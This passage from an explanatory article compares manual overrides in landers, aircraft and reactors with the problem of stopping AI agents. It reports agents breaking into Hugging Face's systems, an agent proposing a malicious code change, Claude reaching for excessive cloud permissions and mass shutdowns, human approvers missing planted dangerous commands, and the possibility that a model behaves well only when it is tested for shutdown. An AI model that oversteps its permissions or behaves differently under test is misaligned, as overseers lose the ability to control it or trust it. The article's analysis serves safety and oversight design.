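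Lack of practice is easier to fix for a landing than for most emergencies, because the crew knows when it will land. They can practise shortly beforehand, as cosmonauts do before a manual docking. Making the simulator realistic is harder, because nobody will have measured how a crewed Starship handles near the lunar surface.

Manual controls also add displays, switches and software that can fail. Engineers have to test how all of these interact with the automatic system, which takes time they could otherwise spend improving the automation.

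The Soviet space shuttle Buran is often cited as an example of what automation can do without a pilot. On its only flight, in November 1988, it landed itself in gusts of up to 20 metres per second and stopped about 3 metres from the runway's centre line. Two cosmonauts had complained to the Communist Party's Central Committee that Buran's designers relied too much on automation. Rambler's *У NASA и SpaceX возникли разногласия по управлению лунным модулем* quotes the chief designer, Yuri Semenov, who felt that the landing had proved the cosmonauts wrong.

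One landing can't settle the argument, however impressive it was. Semenov wanted to keep manual control as a backup, with automation flying the spacecraft and people stepping in only if it could not handle the situation. This is close to what NASA requires of its landers.

The crash of Air France flight 447 shows a limit to the case for removing manual controls. In 2009 ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots responded wrongly, stalled the aircraft and crashed into the sea. Hackaday's *How Advanced Autopilots Make Airplanes Safer When Humans Go AWOL* uses the crash to argue for either more automation or better training. Taking away the pilots' controls would not have prevented the crash, because nothing else was flying the aircraft. Designers can safely remove a manual control only if the automation can keep working,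 or reach a safe state, after the failures that would otherwise make it hand over control.

### Comparing errors prevented with errors introduced

A manual control is worth keeping for safety if it prevents more accidents than it causes. For a lander, this means:

*q* × *s* > (1 − *q*) × *r* × *w* + *c*

Here *q* is the probability that the automatic landing fails, and *s* is the probability that the crew then saves it. On the other side, *r* is the probability that the crew takes over when the automation would have succeeded, *w* is the probability that such a takeover ends in an accident, and *c* is the probability that the added equipment causes an accident.

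Suppose, using invented figures, that crews save half of the landings that would have failed. They also take over in 5% of the landings that would have succeeded, and crash in 4% of those takeovers. The added equipment causes an accident in 1 landing in 1,000. Whether the manual control is worth keeping then depends on how often the automation would fail without it.

| Accidents per 10,000 landings | Automation fails 1 time in 100 | Automation fails 1 time in 1,000 |
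|---|---|---|
| Prevented by the crew | 50 | 5 |
| Caused by unnecessary takeovers | 20 | 20 |
| Caused by the added equipment | 10 | 10 |
| Net effect of manual control | 20 fewer | 25 more |

With these figures, the control stops being worthwhile once the automation fails in fewer than about one in 170 landings. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take about 500 automatic landings without a failure to show that Starship had reached that point, and NASA requires one. This gap is the best argument for keeping the control on the first missions, but the argument depends on crews being able to save a failing landing.

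Crews may be much less able to save a failed landing than the example assumes. If dust blocks the landing sensors, it may also block the view from the windows. If crews could save only 10% of failed landings, then even with automation that fails 1 time in 100, manual control would prevent 10 accidents per 10,000 landings and cause 30. To estimate *s*, NASA would have to test astronauts in situations in which the automation fails, rather than in ordinary practice landings.

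Unnecessary takeovers could also be more common. If crews took over every time, as the Apollo commanders did, the control would be worth keeping only if fewer than about one in 250 unnecessary takeovers ended in an accident. The Apollo record is far too short to show an accident rate that low.

NASA accepts up to a 1 in 40 chance of losing the crew during lunar operations, according to Spaceflight Now. In the example with less reliable automation, manual control lowers the risk by about 1 in 500, or 8% of that limit. New Space Economy reports that current estimates put Starship within NASA's limits. It also reports that early Apollo and space shuttle flights were riskier than NASA believed at the time. If Starship's automation is also worse than NASA estimates, manual control will be more valuable.

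Partial manual control is another option. An astronaut could pick a safer landing spot and let the computer fly there, as Apollo's controls also allowed. This would use the astronaut's judgement about the ground without requiring them to balance a 52-metre rocket by hand. It would reduce the harm from unnecessary takeovers, but would be of little use if the computer had failed.

### When automation backs up the person

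Designers can also reverse the arrangement, so that a person does the work and automation steps in when the person fails. US Air Force F-16s have had an automatic ground collision avoidance system since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has almost no time to respond, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot.

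In 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dived at high speed. His instructor, flying another aircraft, radioed him to recover. No manual control could have helped the student while he was unconscious, but the aircraft's automatic system pulled it out of the dive, and he regained consciousness.

The US military and the aircraft's manufacturer say the system has saved more than ten pilots. This evidence is stronger than most override records because flight recordings show where each aircraft was heading and what its pilot did. But some of those pilots might have pulled up at the last moment without it. The system's failure probability also can't be calculated from saves alone, because they leave out the times it should have acted and didn't.

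The comparison of errors prevented and introduced also applies to automatic interventions, where the errors introduced are false activations rather than unnecessary takeovers. The F-16 system's designers ranked not interfering with the pilot above avoiding a collision, so the system waits as long as it can before acting, and the pilot can override it. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and its false activations contributed to both 737 MAX crashes.

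Garmin's Autoland, a system for small aircraft, can choose an airport, contact air traffic control and land without help if the pilot is incapacitated. Its first use in a real emergency came in December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots on board lost cabin pressure. According to Hackaday, the pilots put on their oxygen masks, but the system had already responded to the cabin conditions. They left it on because they did not know how serious the problem was, and it landed the aircraft safely.

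The pilots were conscious and could have taken over, so the flight does not show that Autoland saved their lives, but it does show why such a system could matter. In 2005 a Helios Airways Boeing 737 failed to pressurise, and its pilots lost consciousness from lack of oxygen. The autopilot kept the plane flying until the fuel ran out, and all 121 people on board died. An automatic landing system might have saved them, but the unconscious pilots could not have used even a better manual control.

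An automatic backup is not affected by boredom or forgotten training, and engineers can test it thousands of times, but it can handle only the dangers its designers expected. In the King Air, the pilots and the system could each cover for some of the other's weaknesses. The system could land the plane if the pilots passed out, and the pilots could switch it off if it did something dangerous.

### Reactors that need no operator action

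Some newer reactor designs go further and remove the need for human action in an emergency. The US company NuScale says its small reactors can shut down and cool themselves indefinitely without operators, electricity or extra water. If that is correct, operators could prevent few of the accidents the designers have analysed. But they could still interfere with the cooling, as operators at Three Mile Island did when they cut back the emergency pumps.

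The United States still requires trained people at such plants. In 2021 the NRC accepted a plan for three licensed operators to run up to 12 NuScale reactors from one control room. Under rules the NRC first proposed in 2024, plants that do not rely on people to control an accident could use operators who qualify through the plants' own programmes and have no individual NRC licence. Someone would still have to monitor the plant and be able to shut the reactor down at any time.

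Keeping the shutdown control makes sense even if operators almost never need it. It takes one action and very little skill, and using it by mistake mostly just loses electricity. In the formula, *w* is close to zero, so the control is worth having if it has even a small chance of stopping an accident nobody foresaw. A control that let operators turn off the cooling would need a much stronger justification. Lander designers face a harder choice because a lander just above the ground cannot simply stop, and a mistaken takeover could kill the crew.

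## Can people reliably stop an AI system?

Ending the program is usually enough to stop a chatbot that only answers questions. An AI agent is harder to stop because it carries out a task over many steps with tools such as email, company files or a bank account, and its actions can keep having effects after the program ends.

### What stopping an agent involves

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. Ten copies of the agent send 60 payments a minute between them. After a faulty update, one payment in 20 goes to the wrong account, which makes three wrong payments a minute. The staff then have four jobs:

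1. Halt the process. Every copy has to stop, along with any other programs the agent has started. Many computer systems restart a program automatically when it ends, so staff may have to switch that off too.
2. Cut its access. If staff cancel the digital key that the agent uses at the bank, even a copy that nobody has found can't send more payments.
3. Deal with the payments already sent. The bank will carry them out unless someone cancels them.
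4. Keep paying the suppliers. Whoever takes over needs a reliable record of which payments went through, or they will pay some bills twice and miss others.

If staff notice the fault after 20 minutes and need five more to halt the agent and cut its access, it will have sent 75 wrong payments. If the bank holds every payment for 30 minutes before releasing it, staff can still cancel all 75. But if they take 40 minutes to notice, the agent will have sent 135 by the time they halt it, and the bank will already have released the 45 from the first 15 minutes.

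The fourth job also affects how quickly people act. A company with no other way to pay its bills has a reason to wait until it is sure something is wrong. It could make the decision easier by letting staff block only payments to new accounts while other payments continue.

### How closely people watch agents

The best data on people supervising AI agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software and running commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask permission before each command. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed.

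Reviewers who approve almost every command may still be careful. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of commands. To find out what reviewers miss, someone has to plant dangerous commands and count how many the reviewers approve.

Anthropic tested whether people would stop a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more earlier requests.

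With so many testers, chance cannot explain the low figure, which has a 95% range of about 12% to 16%. But the result may not apply directly to ordinary work, because the testers had none of their own code or data to lose and so may have cared less than a real user would. The fall during long sessions may also be partly due to differences between the testers who saw many requests and those who saw few.

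Many users stop reviewing individual commands. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off Claude Code's permission requests or told it not to ask again about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off.

People also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. In an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to the technology news site The Decoder. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%, Blockchain News reported. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

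Experienced users may have stopped checking every step and started watching for signs of trouble, which could be a better use of their attention. Some of the change may also come from users adjusting a default they find too cautious, a possibility Anthropic raises in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which appears to be a copy of the company's account of the study. Like the disengagement counts for test cars, the interruption rate leaves out the times when someone should have stepped in and didn't.

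### Does a human approver make an agent safer?

These figures support the view that a human approver gives only an appearance of safety. A company can say that a person must approve every action, even though that person would approve almost anything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the cause "approval fatigue".

Anthropic's alternative is a classifier, a program that checks each action before it runs and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. It blocked 89% of the commands planted in the experiment. The published counts also show how often the person and the classifier failed together:

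| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The second row is the relevant one for a person acting as a backstop to the classifier. People approved 110 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, a conditional failure probability of 95%. Adding a person would have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11.0% to only 10.4%. If people and the classifier had failed independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 instead of 6. The commands that were hard for the classifier therefore also seem to have been harder for people.

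The 10% failure probability that the process industry usually assumes would have been wrong by a factor of more than nine for this approver.

Anthropic was arguing for a change to its own product, and some of its other evidence is weaker. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model judged the harm. In a separate test, even after Anthropic had improved the classifier, it missed 7% of attacks written by Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation.

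In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for individual and team subscribers. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Users will therefore see fewer requests, and those they do see will come in sessions where something may already be wrong. The experiment did not test whether people pay more attention to a rare request than the testers did to their fiftieth, or are so used to leaving the agent alone that they approve it without thinking.

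The case for keeping a human approver is strongest for a few important decisions. People rejected plans far more often than commands, which suggests that they do think about some of an agent's requests. Many of those rejections, though, were probably about taste rather than danger. A person may also have information that the classifier lacks, such as whether the company really hired a new supplier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the production systems that customers depend on.

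Nobody could properly review 60 payments a minute, but a finance officer could check the first payment to each new account, perhaps five a day, against the contract before approving it. The company could then plant a false request every month to measure how many the officer catches. If the officer approved most of them, the company should not rely on this check.

### Who stopped the agents in July 2026

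In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the break-in but did not know who was running the agents, and OpenAI, which could have halted them, did not know about the break-in.

The agents were active in Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to pick out real threats from routine activity, raised the alarm. Staff then cancelled the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, dates the detection only to "earlier this week" and does not give the time from detection to containment.

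OpenAI detected the activity on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began, and started revoking credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face for help revoking others. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised that both companies were dealing with the same incident only when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. Hugging Face had therefore successfully cut off access before anyone at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop.

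OpenAI had missed earlier chances to step in. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that people at the company noticed unauthorised activity by agents in May and tried to end it. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the managers who dealt with it did not know what the agents had been doing or why it mattered. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also reports that the company missed several warning signs. Staff at Salem similarly overlooked the first breaker failure.

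Hugging Face's response also depended on AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but the commercial models staff first tried refused because the providers' safety filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. Hugging Face now advises others to have such a model ready before an incident. A drill with realistic attack records would probably have revealed the problem.

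Staff responded faster to a smaller incident that month. On 28 July security monitoring at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, flagged data leaving a system on which staff were testing an agent. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. After finding that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a public software project, the team declared a security incident and stopped all related tests. The alert had reached people who understood the test and could end it, whereas the people handling the outage at OpenAI lacked the information they needed to recognise the danger.

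### What rules and guidance require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants. Overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. The article also addresses the tendency to trust automated output too much, but it does not require timed drills or regular tests of the button. An agent that only pays suppliers would probably not count as high-risk.

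The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. Under the proposal, the duties would apply to uses such as recruitment no later than December 2027.

California has considered a more specific requirement, a "kill switch" for the most advanced models. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, the governor asked a state agency to report by 16 November on whether the law should require one, with an independent organisation checking on an ongoing basis that it works. The order did not itself require an emergency shutoff. The checks would be a form of proof test, but the order sets no interval between them and no time limit for stopping a model.

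CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes a requirement for independently verified shutdown plans. Neither article mentions a time limit or a schedule of drills. One successful demonstration would be very weak evidence that a shutdown will work in an emergency.

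The independence of the checks also matters. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters. The panel suggested that state officials could assign auditors instead of letting companies choose their own.

*California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, from UA.News, describes nonbinding recommendations under which a shutdown order would take effect at once, even if the company challenged it in court. Officials would first need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. Such an order could help with a danger that grows over several days, as in July, but would be far too slow to stop the payment agent. California cannot use this power unless its legislature creates it.

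Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026. Formal guidance will replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC recommends keeping an emergency shutdown capability so that an organisation can rapidly "pull the plug" on an agent, CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* reports. Its earlier guidance tells organisations to decide, before deploying an agent, who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Naming someone helps only if warnings reach that person, and at OpenAI they did not.

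Microsoft has drafted a code of conduct for its own models that requires them to accept shutdown. A model that follows this rule will be easier to stop, but one that has gone wrong may not follow it. Some ways of stopping a system don't depend on its cooperation. For example, an AI agent that makes payments can be stopped from doing so by cancelling its access key at the bank.

Shipping has a more demanding standard, which requires crews to practise emergency steering at least every three months. A similar rule for AI agents could require staff to stop every copy of a working agent in unannounced drills. They would record the time from the alert to the agent's last action in any outside system, and check that customers still received the service.

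### Which lessons carry over from aviation and nuclear power

At Salem, the manual signal had its own route to the breakers. The signal to stop an AI agent should likewise not pass through the agent or any system the agent can change.

Agents can change more than their users intend. In one case Anthropic describes, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the company's cloud account. In another, Claude tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 units of a computing system. A classifier blocked both actions. An agent with that much control could accidentally switch off monitoring or restore access that someone had just removed.

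The lessons about time carry over less well. A pilot who takes ten seconds to respond may still save the aircraft, while a fast agent could delete a company's files before anyone has read the alert. People cannot be the main protection against harm that happens this quickly. But designers can often give people more time, as the bank's 30-minute hold does for payments. Pausing an agent is also usually safer than switching off an autopilot, because most agent tasks can be interrupted without immediate harm. The exceptions are agents that run something continuously, such as a hospital's bed allocation, where staff need another way to keep the service going.

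Stopping an AI system may mean stopping many copies, a problem that a reactor crew does not have. If a stop command works on each copy 99% of the time, and a company runs 1,000 copies, about ten will keep running. If the failures are independent, the chance that every copy stops is about 0.004% (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). Cancelling a key that all the copies share could stop their payments at once, but if that one mechanism failed, all of them would keep running. Neither method would stop copies that other people run. The developer of GLM-5.2, for example, could not have switched off the copy on Hugging Face's machines.

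The hardest difference to address is that an AI system may affect whether its own stop mechanism works. A valve behaves the same whether or not an engineer is testing it, and the usual proof-test formula relies on this. An AI model might detect a shutdown test and comply, then act differently in ordinary use. If so, even hundreds of successful tests would give little assurance that it would stop in a real emergency.

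Engineers can reduce this problem by relying on stops that work whatever the model does, and by testing those stops most often. If the bank checks keys on its own computers and the agent cannot issue itself a new one, the bank will refuse a cancelled key however the agent behaves. Staff can then test that part of the stop much as they would test a valve.
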